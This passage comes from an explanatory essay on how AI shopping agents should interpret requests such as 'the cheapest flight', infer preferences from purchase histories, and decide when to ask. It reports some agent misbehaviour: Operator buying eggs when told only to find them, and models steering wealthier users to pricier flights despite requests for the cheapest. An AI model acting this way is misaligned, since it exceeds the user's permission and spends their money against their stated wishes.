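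The model only partly fits shopping or fare searches. Buyers do care about several features, and "cheapest" scores only one. But the model also assumes that the omitted features compete with price, and often they don't. Ennen and colleagues found that nonstop tickets were cheaper on average than connecting ones in 75% of the markets they compared. *Estimating Passenger Benefits from Airline Service Quality* (Brueckner and Flores-Fillol, 2026) reports mean US fares in 2019 of $236 for nonstop trips and $294 for connecting ones, although the connecting trips were also longer. On many routes, then, an agent that looks only at price may well book a nonstop flight. However, a literal agent picks the cheapest ticket on a given Friday, and average fares don't show whether that ticket is nonstop.

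The proof also assumes that the agent can make small adjustments, but a shop sells a fixed list of products. An agent can't trade ten minutes of travel time for a dollar unless an airline offers that exact flight, so the cheapest option need not be the worst in other ways. The loss also can't grow without limit, because the agent can only choose from the flights that airlines sell. The worst option may be much worse in an online marketplace open to any seller, where a cheap bag of coffee could be stale, fake or never arrive.

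### Why a larger catalogue makes it worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's floor helps explain why the size of a catalogue matters, although they do not discuss catalogue size. Extra listings can lower the cheapest price but never raise it, and they can also lower the floor under everything else. Suppose a wider search finds a fourth flight at $119, with three stops and a travel time of 26 hours. The literal agent switches to it to save another $10, and the true cost rises from $629 to $1,019. An agent that knew the true cost would ignore the new flight.

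Adding more flights to the search can save at most another $129, the whole price of Flight A, but there is no limit to how much more inconvenient the agent's chosen flight can be.

Searching more listings can make a literal agent more likely to buy a bad product. Suppose one coffee listing in a hundred is for a stale bag, and sellers price stale bags below all the fresh ones. A buyer who picks a listing at random gets stale coffee 1% of the time. An agent that buys the cheapest coffee gets it whenever the catalogue contains at least one stale bag. The chance of that is about 10% with 10 independent listings, 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500. A person who stops after the first page of results has some protection because they compare fewer listings.

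This depends on stale bags being cheap because they are stale. If price were unrelated to freshness, the agent would get stale coffee 1% of the time regardless of catalogue size, and extra listings would only lower the price it paid. Larger catalogues also contain more genuine bargains. The danger is greatest where low prices often result from defects that the agent's score leaves out.

### The stated criterion as evidence

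An agent can avoid much of this by treating the stated criterion as a clue to what the buyer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea for robots. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The function rewards the robot for reaching its target quickly and keeping off the grass. Alice never thinks of lava, so the function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

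A robot can do better if it takes into account where Alice expected it to work. On grass and dirt, a function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote, so her not mentioning lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Grice's account of conversation, with the engineer as the speaker.

They tested the method on simulated maps, training on 70% dirt and 30% grass and then adding 5% lava. Robots using it ended up in lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally, even in a harder version where no sensor directly identified lava. All the methods did worse when the robot first had to sort the ground into familiar types, because it could mistake lava for the target.

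For the buyer, the flights they had in mind are the grass and dirt, and a 14-hour journey is the lava. Adapted to an instruction, the method's central assumption is:

P(words | preferences, options in mind) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how well the result would satisfy the buyer's real preferences if an agent followed the instruction literally, choosing only from the options the buyer had in mind. The number β measures how reliably the buyer chooses a suitable instruction. When β is zero, the choice is random.

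Suppose buyers can say only "cheapest" or "fastest", β is 0.02 per dollar, and 10% of buyers care only about price. The rest have the true costs given above. One buyer imagines a few nonstop flights that all take the same time, so asking for "fastest" would only mean paying about $40 more on average. Another buyer has seen flights A, B and C.

| Options in mind | Price-only buyer says "cheapest" | Other buyer says "cheapest" | Posterior for price-only |
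|---|---|---|---|
| Similar nonstop flights | 69% | 69% | 10% |
| Flights A, B and C | 69% | 0.04% | 99% |

In the first case, both kinds of buyer are equally likely to say "cheapest", so the word is no evidence of how much the buyer values time, and the posterior stays at the 10% prior. In the second case, the word is almost conclusive evidence that the buyer doesn't value time, because a buyer who did would be very unlikely to ask for Flight A after seeing it.

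If these are the only two kinds of buyer, booking A has the lowest expected loss only when the agent is more than about 93% sure that the buyer cares only about price. B is best between about 85% and 93%, and C is best below that. The threshold for A is high because wrongly booking A costs $386, compared with $39 for wrongly booking C.

The answer is sensitive to β. Halving β, which assumes a more careless buyer, lowers the 99% to 76%. The agent would then book C even for a buyer who had looked at all three flights and asked for the cheapest.

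Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more cautious rule. Their robot sampled plausible reward functions and chose the route that did best under the least favourable one. They needed a reference point for this because a reward means little on its own. For flights, one simple reference point is the best flight for each kind of buyer. The largest possible loss is then $386 for A, $111 for B and $39 for C, so the agent books C.

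As they acknowledge, such caution also steers the robot away from good surprises, "like a giant pot of gold". A shopping agent this cautious might reject an excellent fare because it came from an unfamiliar airline. Their reward functions are also weighted sums of features, which can't properly represent a 9 a.m. deadline unless "arrives by nine" is already one of the features.

The biggest difficulty for a shopping agent is knowing which options the buyer had in mind. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), lists what the original inverse reward design method assumes is known, including the set of reward functions the designer could have chosen and how the robot would behave under each. Alice tested her robot in a particular place, but a buyer who types a request on a phone leaves no record of the options they had in mind, so the agent has to guess, perhaps from what people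 usually book on that route.

### Simpler safeguards

Several cruder remedies need no probabilities. The most obvious is an assumed limit, such as at most one stop. The agent then books Flight B, and the buyer's loss compared with C falls from $386 to $111. But the agent still gives no weight to time or stops within the limit. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the limit only raises the floor, and the agent will tend to push towards it. If it may book anything under eight hours, it will accept seven and three-quarters to save a dollar. A fixed limit also doesn't suit every route, since a cap that works for Boston could rule out every flight to a remote island.

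The agent can instead reject options that are extreme on a feature the buyer did not mention. If it rejects any flight that takes more than three times as long as the quickest, it rules out A and books B. If the cut-off is twice as long, it also rules out B and books C. Either rule prevents the worst outcome, but the choice between them is arbitrary. Comparing each flight with the quickest is safer than comparing it with the typical listing, because 14 hours may look average in a list of mostly terrible connections.

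An agent should also double-check any option that is extreme on the stated feature. Operator reported a $13 internet plan to Geoffrey Fowler after misreading a page, and the suspiciously low price could have prompted it to check.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse another remedy, in which the agent leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any increase in the score then makes the person better off, as long as the score values the included attributes correctly. This suits repeat purchases. An agent asked to find the buyer's usual coffee for less could keep the roast, size and delivery date the same and change only the price. But a first trip to Boston has no earlier state to preserve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also warn that it is hard to leave a large and unknown set of attributes unchanged. They favour letting the person revise the score as the work proceeds, which for a shopping agent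 could mean asking the buyer.

For flights, a default trade-off may be better than any of these limits. The agent could add $30 to the price for every hour of travel and choose the lowest total. It would choose Flight C at any rate above $6.33 an hour, so it doesn't need to know the buyer's exact value of time. Economists have measured that value for air travel, but an agent would struggle to find a similar estimate of what buyers will pay for fresher coffee.

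### When the agent invents constraints

If the agent books Flight C for a buyer who cares only about price, the buyer pays $39 (30%) more than the fare they asked for, for a preference they don't have. Over 26 such trips a year, they would waste more than $1,000.

On these three flights, inventing a constraint costs far less than missing one, but this depends on the fares. A buyer with the $30 and $40 rates would pay up to $425 extra to avoid A's longer journey and two stops. On a route where the nonstop flight cost $400 more than the cheapest one, an agent that assumed those rates would still book the nonstop. This would leave a buyer who shared those rates $25 better off, but it would waste $400 for one who did not.

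Overspending is also harder to notice. A buyer will notice a 14-hour journey, but someone who gets a nonstop flight may never learn that a cheaper one existed. If developers judge their agents by complaints, they will hear much more about missed constraints than about invented ones. The four categories in the test by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter all concern agents that are too literal, so the test gives developers little reason to keep an agent from inventing constraints.

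Invented hard limits do more damage than invented preferences because they remove options entirely. An agent that makes five independent guesses, each ruling out 30% of a catalogue, is left with 17% of it. The best remaining price will usually be higher than in the full catalogue, and the buyer never sees the excluded options.

Many travellers who ask for the cheapest flight may mean exactly that. In *The Importance of Direct Routes for Air Travel Itinerary Choices*, Moleman, Kroesen and colleagues (2024) asked 1,211 Dutch travellers to choose between hypothetical flights to New York or Singapore. Their statistical model divided the travellers into a time-sensitive group (about 32%) and a price-sensitive group (about 68%). The time-sensitive group would pay roughly €306 extra for a direct flight, though this estimate is imprecise. The price-sensitive group would pay about €28 extra, which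 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Yet the price-sensitive travellers would still pay about €71 to shorten the trip by an hour. Surveys like this tend to exaggerate what people will pay, as Moleman and colleagues note, and 90% of the respondents were men. But even a tenth of €71 would be enough to favour Flight C over A. An agent can therefore reasonably assume that the Boston buyer dislikes a needless 11.5 hours of travel, whichever group the buyer belongs to. It would be wrong about most of these travellers, though, if it assumed they would pay extra for a direct flight that takes about the same time.

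A buyer's profile is a poor basis for finer guesses, and an agent that upgrades every high earner will often waste money. Moleman and colleagues put only 63% of business travellers in the time-sensitive group. Among people with high incomes, 60% were price-sensitive, as were 58% of those whose employers paid the full fare. Warburg, Bhat and Adler (2006) found that willingness to pay varied substantially even among business passengers who looked identical in the data.

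Booking records can mislead an agent too. Airlines charge more when demand is high, so an analysis that ignores this will mistake people who had to travel at busy times for people who don't mind high fares. Without a correction, Lurkin and colleagues would have valued an hour of travel time at $64.81 for the cheaper tickets, about 50% more than their final estimate of $43.36. An agent with the same bias would overpay for faster flights. In the flight-booking experiment by Lin and colleagues, some people tried to describe everything they wanted, but their trade-offs were still ambiguous. For example, an agent can't tell from a stated preference for short flights how much the traveller would pay to save an hour.

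### Telling the two kinds of buyer apart

The most useful evidence is whether the buyer knew what "cheapest" would involve. A buyer who has seen Flight A, or who mentions that the cheap flights take all day, has accepted the long journey, while one who imagines a normal flight has not. An explicit waiver such as "any route will do" is nearly as useful. The buyer's reason for wanting a low fare can also help. "I'm broke this month" makes a literal reading more likely, while "my employer wants the lowest reasonable fare" makes it less likely, because of the word "reasonable".

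Earlier choices show how a buyer weighs price against convenience only if the two were in conflict at the time. Choosing a nonstop flight that was also the cheapest reveals nothing about this, since buyers who prioritise price and buyers who prioritise convenience would both have chosen it. But a buyer who turned down a $20 saving because it added three hours values an hour at more than about $6.67.

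The agent can also gather evidence by reporting the options it rejected. If it books Flight C and mentions that a $129 flight would have taken 14 hours with two stops, a buyer who cares only about price can object. Developers could test this more carefully by showing A and C side by side, before any payment, to buyers who had asked only for "the cheapest flight", and recording how many chose A. That share would replace the invented 10% in the calculation above, at least for similar routes and fare differences.

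## What can past purchases tell the agent?

A buyer who says "order more coffee" leaves the brand to the agent, which can look for it in the buyer's order history. Suppose nine of the last ten orders were for brand A, at $18 a bag. Counting alone suggests a 90% chance that the buyer wants brand A again. But ten orders are a small sample, and the agent also knows something about coffee drinkers in general. Suppose 20% of them want brand A, and the agent gives that prior the weight of five orders. In effect, it adds five imaginary orders, one of them for brand A, to the ten real ones:

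(1 + 9) / (5 + 10) = 10/15, or about 67%

All the other brands share the remaining third, so brand A is still much the best guess.

The right weight for the prior depends on how loyal coffee drinkers are. If most of them stick to one brand, a few orders are enough to show which one, so the prior should count for little. Giving it the weight of one order would make the estimate 84%. If most people switch freely, nine orders for brand A may be partly luck, so the prior should count for more. Giving it the weight of 20 orders would make the estimate 43%.

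Now suppose brand A's price doubles to $36 and brand B's falls from $25 to $18. If brand A used to be the only coffee near $18, the buyer may have been following the rule "buy brand A" or the rule "buy whatever costs about $18". The two rules now lead to different purchases, but they predicted the same nine orders. Those orders therefore don't change the odds between the rules, and neither would 90 more at the old prices. The 67% figure describes what the buyer would choose at the old prices.

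### When choices reveal a trade-off

As with the flights, a choice reveals a trade-off only when the buyer had to give something up. Suppose brand A had once risen to $22 while brand B cost $18, and the buyer had stayed with A. Brand A would be worth at least $4 a bag more to them than B. If they had switched to B when A reached $28, the difference would be less than $10. Those two orders would be more useful to the agent than all nine repeat orders at $18, because it could infer from them that it should buy B when A costs $36, which is $18 more than B.

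The agent also has to know which alternatives the buyer rejected. An order history usually lists only what someone bought and what they paid. If every coffee in the shop went up by $4 that week, paying $22 for brand A shows no particular loyalty to it.

Researchers can design experiments that contain the conflicts they need. *PriceBench* (2026) tests language models' own preferences when booking by presenting pairs of options and randomly varying the differences between them. It then fits a logit model, which estimates the chance of choosing each option from differences in price, quality and brand. Among the 28 language models tested, the more capable ones had stronger and more consistent preferences. If an agent finds nothing useful in a buyer's history, its choice between brand A and saving $18 may depend on its model's own preferences.

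### Working back from choices to a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a program learns which behaviour scores best. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way, starting from someone's behaviour and estimating the reward function behind it. For purchases, the steps are:

1. List the features that might matter, such as price and travel time.
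2. Write down candidate reward functions that weight those features differently, and give each one a prior probability.
3. For each candidate, calculate how likely a buyer with those weights would have been to make the choice the real buyer made.
4. Combine that figure with the prior to get a posterior, as in the calculation for the word "cheapest".
5. Repeat for each later choice.
6. To make a recommendation, score each new option under every candidate, average the scores by probability, and pick the best.

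In this example, a buyer chooses among the three flights to Boston based only on price and time. The agent considers four possible values for an hour of travel and gives each a starting probability of 25%. It assumes buyers are sometimes careless, picking the better of two flights about 2.7 times as often as one that is $10 worse for them. The buyer looks at all three flights and picks Flight C, the nonstop at $168.

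| Value of an hour | Prior | Chance of picking C | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| $4 | 25% | 28% | 12% |
| $30 | 25% | over 99% | 43% |
| $60 | 25% | over 99% | 43% |

The choice nearly rules out $1, but it supports $30 and $60 equally because buyers at either rate would almost always pick C. To tell these two apart, the agent needs a choice at a rate between them, such as paying $90 more to arrive two hours sooner, which is $45 an hour. A buyer at $60 an hour would usually accept that, and one at $30 would usually refuse. Until the buyer faces such a choice, the agent should treat both rates as possible.

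The method can explain a choice only in terms of the features on its list. If the buyer picked Flight C because the other two left from a distant airport, but airport distance wasn't on the list, the calculation would attribute the choice to travel time. Lin and colleagues eased this problem in their booking game by using the buyer's words as well as the choices.

### Teaching language models to update

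A language model may not follow anything like these steps when it reads a list of past choices. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how close several models come. In each of five rounds, an assistant saw the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights, recommended one to a simulated traveller, and then learned which flight the traveller had chosen. Each traveller had a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference, which gave 624 possible travellers. After every round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights.

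For comparison, a program called the Bayesian Assistant carries out the six steps exactly and starts by treating all 624 travellers as equally likely. A random guess would be right 33% of the time.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

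Most of the models learned little after the first choice. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the test to 30 rounds produced a meaningful improvement. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. These models tended to optimise for price even though nobody had asked for the cheapest flight.

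The human scores show that the task is hard, and the choice of travellers probably made it harder. About 40% of the simulated travellers preferred higher fares, so common sense about what people want was often misleading.

Qiu and colleagues then gave three smaller models further training on example conversations with either an assistant that always recommended the right flight or the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. Gemma 2 9B reached 61% after training on the right answers and 76% after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. This is probably because the evidence available in round one isn't enough to work out the right answer, so seeing that answer teaches a model little about how to reach it, whereas the Bayesian Assistant's guess follows from what it has seen. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a web shopping task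 with real products.

A trained model may make good recommendations without keeping track of what the traveller might want. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined Gemma 2 9B's internal activity to see whether it does keep track. The version that learned from the Bayesian Assistant matched that program's recommendations 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that learned from right answers. The researchers could also read estimates of the traveller's preferences from its middle layers. Altering those estimates shifted its recommendations to some extent, which suggests that the model was partly relying on them. Replacing one of the traveller's five choices with a random one made no significant difference to how well the model matched the Bayesian Assistant, but replacing three did.

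Untrained models did better in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, by Gupta, Corona and colleagues, which found that models shown the results of a biased coin broadly update as Bayes' rule requires, and that their errors come mainly from poor priors. Much of the difference may arise because a chosen flight is evidence about four preferences at once, while a coin flip is direct evidence of the coin's bias. The flight results also come from models that are now well out of date, and the simulated travellers never changed their minds or bought tickets for anyone else.

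### Agents with a long record to search

A real agent may have to find the relevant choices among thousands of other events. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents an invented user's phone history, with 3,051 events in 26 apps, and had them carry out 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The history shows which restaurant is the usual one, but not tomorrow's party size.

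Of the requirements that the history settled, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 76.3% and the weakest met 62.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored much higher, 91.6%, on operating the apps. It got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks, partly because many tasks also depended on facts that only the user could supply.

Missing about a quarter of the details is a poor result given how clear the evidence was. Where the history was weak or mixed, Ning and colleagues edited it until it supported one answer. But about 27% of the tasks required the agent to take a preference shown in one app and apply it in another, which is harder than looking up the last coffee order.

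A user's history can also add very little. *Beyond expert users* (2026) reports minimal gains from giving shopping agents a user's past product ratings. This is consistent with the phone results, because Ning and colleagues made sure the answer was in the record. A five-star rating for a tent may not help an agent infer which stove the same person wants, especially if they have not yet formed a preference.

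Other recent tests use messier records. *MemoryCD* (2026) draws on the histories of real users in 12 domains, and *PersonaTrail* (2026) requires agents to infer preferences from long, noisy browsing trails. Many agents handle this much data by storing conclusions about the user in long-term memory. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that this memory is prone to overload and stale content. *Shopping Companion* (2026) adds that an error about a preference can spread through later steps. For example, an agent that misremembers which coffee machine a buyer owns will choose the wrong capsules, and perhaps later the wrong descaler.

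*BehaviorMem* (2026) builds a memory from real e-commerce behaviour. It stores each conclusion with the events that support it and revises conclusions over time. An agent that has stored only "likes brand A" can't correct that conclusion when it learns that some of the brand A orders were gifts.

### How a history misleads

The coffee calculation assumes that the buyer freely chose every bag for their own use and that nothing has changed since. Those assumptions are wrong in several ordinary situations.

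Sometimes the buyer was choosing for someone else. If three of the nine brand A orders were presents for a sister, then six of the buyer's own seven orders were for brand A, and the estimate falls from 67% to (1 + 6) / (5 + 7), or 58%. A separate delivery address or a gift message would help the agent spot these orders. Shared accounts are harder because the agent needs to know who is asking. If one partner placed the nine orders for brand A and the other placed the tenth, for decaf, an agent relying on the combined history would choose the wrong coffee whenever the decaf drinker placed the order.

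An agent can't tell from employer-paid trips how much of their own money a traveler would spend on comfort. A consultant who always flies business class at a client's expense may take the cheapest seat on a family holiday. An agent could keep separate records for each payment card to distinguish work trips from personal ones, but some people pay for work trips themselves and claim the money back.

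One-off trips can also mislead an agent. A buyer who once booked a suite for a honeymoon may never want another, but that one booking could strongly influence the agent. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that models could make extreme estimates of what a user would pay when given hints that the user might prefer expensive options.

Stock-outs make a loyal buyer look less loyal. If the tenth order was for brand B only because brand A had sold out, it isn't evidence against a preference for brand A. Excluding that order raises the estimate to (1 + 9) / (5 + 9), or 71%. The agent can exclude it for this reason only if someone recorded what was in stock that day.

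When circumstances or tastes change, older orders become worse evidence. A simple remedy is to give each order 80% of the weight of the one after it. The chance of brand A is then 56% if the single exception was the oldest order, and 47% if it was the most recent, because the buyer may have started to switch. The plain count gives 67% in both cases. But discounting old orders also discards good evidence about buyers whose tastes are stable, and it reacts too slowly to a sudden change, such as a doctor's advice to give up caffeine. Ning and colleagues include ten tasks with a shift of this sort. In one, a traveller who used to book window seats has chosen the aisle for several months.

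Another problem is that people sometimes want to stop buying what they usually buy. André, Carmon and colleagues (2017), in *Consumer Choice and Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a smoker who is trying to quit. An algorithm that learns from the smoker's past purchases will keep suggesting cigarettes. André and colleagues also worry that recommendations based on past choices could keep people's tastes from developing as they otherwise would.

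An agent can overestimate a buyer's habit if it counts its own purchases as evidence. Suppose it reorders brand A ten more times and the buyer never objects. Counting these orders would raise the estimate from 67% to (1 + 19) / (5 + 20), or 80%, although the buyer has made no new choice. The lack of objection is some evidence that the buyer is satisfied, but far weaker evidence than the buyer choosing the same bag again.

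### Project Deal and the second snowboard

With durable goods, a past purchase can be a reason not to buy. Someone who has finished a bag of coffee probably wants another, but someone who has just bought a snowboard probably won't need another for years. In Project Deal, an agent bought a duplicate snowboard that matched the buyer's taste but that the buyer didn't need.

In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees in its San Francisco office about what they might sell and buy. Each employee was then represented by an agent with $100 to spend in a marketplace of their colleagues' agents. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the agents could not check with anyone before closing a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees discovered the duplicate snowboard only when they met to exchange the goods.

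Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had happened on such an accurate model of the employee's preferences. Claude could have avoided the mistake if it had had a list of his sports equipment or had asked him before agreeing to the deal. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think people should deploy agents without any human intervention.

The participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service, though they were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the agent. Their satisfaction was also a poor measure of how well the agents had done. In parallel runs of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. When buying the same item, the stronger model paid $2.45 less on average, and the median price in the market was $12. Yet of the 28 people who had the weaker model in one mixed run and the stronger model in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's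 results.

### Guessing from similar buyers

When a buyer has little or no history, the agent has to rely on its prior. It can improve on the figure for all coffee drinkers by looking at people whose other purchases resemble this buyer's, as online shops do when they list what customers also bought. Suppose half of the people who own the same grinder want brand A. If the agent gives this prior the same weight of five orders, the estimates are:

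| Buyer's own orders | All coffee drinkers (prior 20%) | Owners of the same grinder (prior 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% |
| 9 of 10 for brand A | 67% | 77% |
| 90 of 100 for brand A | 87% | 88% |

Comparing a buyer with similar buyers helps the agent a great deal with a first order but hardly at all by the hundredth, when the buyer's own purchases are better evidence. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) reports a related complaint from a researcher who studied an AI shopping assistant in a clothes shop, that AI systems offer choices that suit the average consumer and not the individual.

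Shared purchases are fairly direct evidence of shared tastes. Income, job and neighbourhood are much weaker evidence, but agents use them anyway. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) invented 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each made the same requests, such as help with travel to a meeting in Chicago, and the agent recommended options from a fixed list of 200. Eight of the 13 models tested systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users.

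On average, the agents recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $85 more than the ones they chose when they knew nothing about the user, and flights to poorer users that cost $51 less. The largest gap for flights was $198, with Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could infer a user's wealth from emails unrelated to the trip, even without a profile that stated it. In one case, a user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although a $91 economy seat was on the list.

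A price gap isn't always a mistake, since wealthier travellers may value their time more on average. Because the users were invented, the experiment can't show how many real people would have welcomed the more expensive flight, but most of the high earners in Moleman and colleagues' survey were price-sensitive. An expensive recommendation is much harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest option, yet some agents still took wealth into account in that case.

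Hiding financial details from the agent largely solves the problem. When Priyanshu and colleagues did this, price gaps of $92 to $198 for flights shrank to $17 or less. Hiding other details did not reliably help. Without employment information, GPT-5.5's gap for health insurance grew from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model relied more on the financial details it still had.

The tendency was already present in gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. When *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment with sponsored flights on this model, raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 made it 78 to 80 percentage points more likely to recommend the sponsored, more expensive flight. Raising the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended that flight by at most seven points.

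Stereotyped guesses can also deprive poorer users of good options. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that one model, Mistral, recommended universities with a 41% lower reputation score to users it took to be lower class than to those it took to be upper class. Some users in the first group might have won a scholarship to a better university. This harm is harder to notice than the high price of a $601 ticket, because applicants may never learn which universities the model left out.

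### Buyers who resist prediction

Even an accurate prediction can change what a buyer chooses. *What we lose when AI does our shopping* (Bartholomew, 2026) describes a study in which people booking travel were told that their choices could be predicted. They then deliberately chose trips that did not match their stated preferences, to reassert their independence.

Bartholomew does not name the study, but it is probably "Threatening free will", a talk that Rom Schrift, Klaus Wertenbroch, Quentin André and Douglas Frank presented at a symposium in Munich in 2017. Three of the four also co-wrote the review by André and colleagues, which summarises the work. The match is not certain because the review mentions only "a consumption context", not travel.

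According to the review, people who believed that a computer program could predict their choices from their measured preferences picked options they liked less. People who heard instead that the program could determine how consistent their choices were with those preferences kept to their favourites. Those who ranked the options rather than choosing one also followed their preferences, even when they had heard about the prediction.

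The review gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so the strength of this reaction is hard to judge. It may also be rare among people who use shopping agents. The participants were making their own choices, whereas someone who says "order more coffee" is asking the agent to predict what they want. André and colleagues expect most people to find such predictions convenient, and to resent them mainly when a choice expresses who they are, such as which charity to support.

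When buyers do resist an agent's predictions, their purchase history also becomes less reliable. An agent that announces "I knew you'd want brand A" may prompt the buyer to pick brand B, and will then store that choice as evidence of a change in taste. The agent could avoid much of this risk by mentioning that the last order was for brand A instead of predicting the next one.

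## When should the agent ask, and when should it go ahead?

An agent may still be unsure what the buyer wants even after it has studied the wording and searched the order history. It can act on its best guess, or it can ask the buyer a clarifying question before it spends any money. But a question makes the buyer stop, read, think and reply, and people use an agent partly to avoid doing that.

Decision theorists weigh the two options by the value of information, which is how much better a choice becomes, on average, once the chooser has learned something:

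value of asking = expected loss without asking − expected loss after the answer

The buyer's loss is how much worse off they are than they would have been with the option that suits them best. The agent should ask a question when the expected reduction in this loss outweighs the inconvenience of the question. If the answer would identify the best option, no expected loss would remain, so the agent should ask whenever the expected loss from acting on its best guess outweighs the inconvenience.

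### Two questions about Boston

The buyer who asked for "the cheapest flight to Boston on Friday" left at least two things open: how much they mind a long journey and which Friday they meant.

The earlier calculation from the wording gave a 13% chance that this buyer cares only about price. If everyone else has the true costs already worked out for the three flights, the nonstop Flight C is easily the best guess. It is wrong only for the price-only buyer, who overpays by $39:

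0.13 × $39 = about $5

A question about travel time is therefore worth at most $5. Suppose the buyer needs eight minutes to notice the message, answer it and get back to what they were doing. At $30 an hour, that interruption costs $4, so asking gains the buyer at most $1 and is barely worthwhile. If the buyer is asleep and there is a 10% chance that the fare will rise by $50 before they reply, waiting adds an expected $5 to the cost, and the agent should book Flight C without asking.

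The same question would be worth more on the student travel site, where the chance of a price-only buyer was 57%. Without asking, the agent would still book C, but the expected loss would be about $22. The value of asking peaks at about $33, when the chance of a price-only buyer is 85% and the agent is about to switch from C to B. Above 85%, the value falls because the agent becomes more certain that the buyer cares only about price.

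For the date, suppose the agent is 70% sure that the buyer means this Friday, not next Friday. If it is wrong, the buyer loses $200, which is Flight C's $168 fare plus the $32 by which the right flight's fare has since risen.

0.30 × $200 = $60

The agent should clearly ask. A wrong guess would lose $200 and asking costs $4, so guessing is better only if the agent is more than 98% sure of the date. Asking is worthwhile even if some buyers answer carelessly. If one in ten buyers names the wrong Friday, the expected loss after asking is $20, so asking is worth $40.

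The size of the possible loss matters more here than the difference in confidence, even though the agent was much less sure about the date (70%) than about the buyer's preferences (87%). An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level, such as 80%, would handle both of these cases correctly but make mistakes in many others. It would interrupt a buyer over a 60–40 doubt between two coffees that differ in price by a dollar, and it would fail to ask about a 2% chance of a nut allergy.

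The agent can also reuse an answer. If the buyer makes 26 similar trips a year, asking once how they weigh money against time is worth about $130, as long as the agent remembers the reply and the buyer's circumstances stay the same. Allergies are even better to ask about early, since they rarely change and affect every food order.

Combining questions also reduces the cost of asking. If resolving each of five small doubts is worth $3, that would not justify five separate $4 interruptions. One message covering all five might cost $4 for the interruption plus 50 cents per question, or $6.50, and would be worth $15. This works only if the message is short enough for the buyer to read properly.

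The calculation assumes that the buyer can answer, which may not be true of someone who hasn't yet worked out what they want. Questions are also easier to answer when they offer specific options. "How do you value your time?" would puzzle most people, but they could answer "$168 nonstop, or $129 with two stops and 14 hours of travel?" in a few seconds, and the agent would then know which flight to book.

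### Bookings the buyer can undo

Free cancellation can change whether the agent should ask about the date. Suppose the buyer can get the full fare back within a day and rebook before prices move, so a wrong ticket costs only $10 in time and trouble. The expected loss then falls from $60 to $3, which is less than the $4 cost of asking, so the agent should book the ticket for this Friday and tell the buyer what it has done.

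But this depends on the buyer noticing the mistake before the cancellation deadline. Otherwise, the loss is $200 again. Even a 2% chance of missing the deadline brings the expected loss back up to about $4, and a 25% chance brings it to about $17. An agent that relies on free cancellation should therefore put the date and the cancellation deadline at the top of its message, which takes most of the effort of asking a question.

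Since 2012, a US Department of Transportation rule has required airlines either to hold a reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours without penalty. The airline chooses which to offer. The rule covers only reservations made at least a week before departure. It binds airlines, so a ticket bought through an online travel agency may come with different terms.

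If the Boston buyer writes on a Wednesday, this Friday is only two days away, so it fails the one-week condition. The rule would apply to next Friday, which is nine days away. Booking this Friday, the likelier date, therefore risks the full $200, and a 30% chance of being wrong makes the expected loss $60. Booking next Friday would be wrong 70% of the time, but each mistake would cost only $10, so the expected loss would be $7. That figure assumes that the buyer always cancels in time and that seats for this Friday don't sell out or go up in price. An agent that looked only at expected losses could end up booking the date it considers less likely. Asking costs $4, which is less than either expected loss.

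Other purchases vary widely in how easily they can be reversed. Many hotel rooms are refundable until a day or two before arrival, and an unopened bag of coffee can usually be returned for the price of postage. Perishable food and discounted event tickets generally can't be returned. An agent can check the terms before it buys, and they often matter more to the decision to ask than anything it could learn about the buyer.

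### Taste and permission

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator only to "find" a dozen cheap eggs, and it bought them for $31.43. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) gives enough detail to separate two things Operator was uncertain about.

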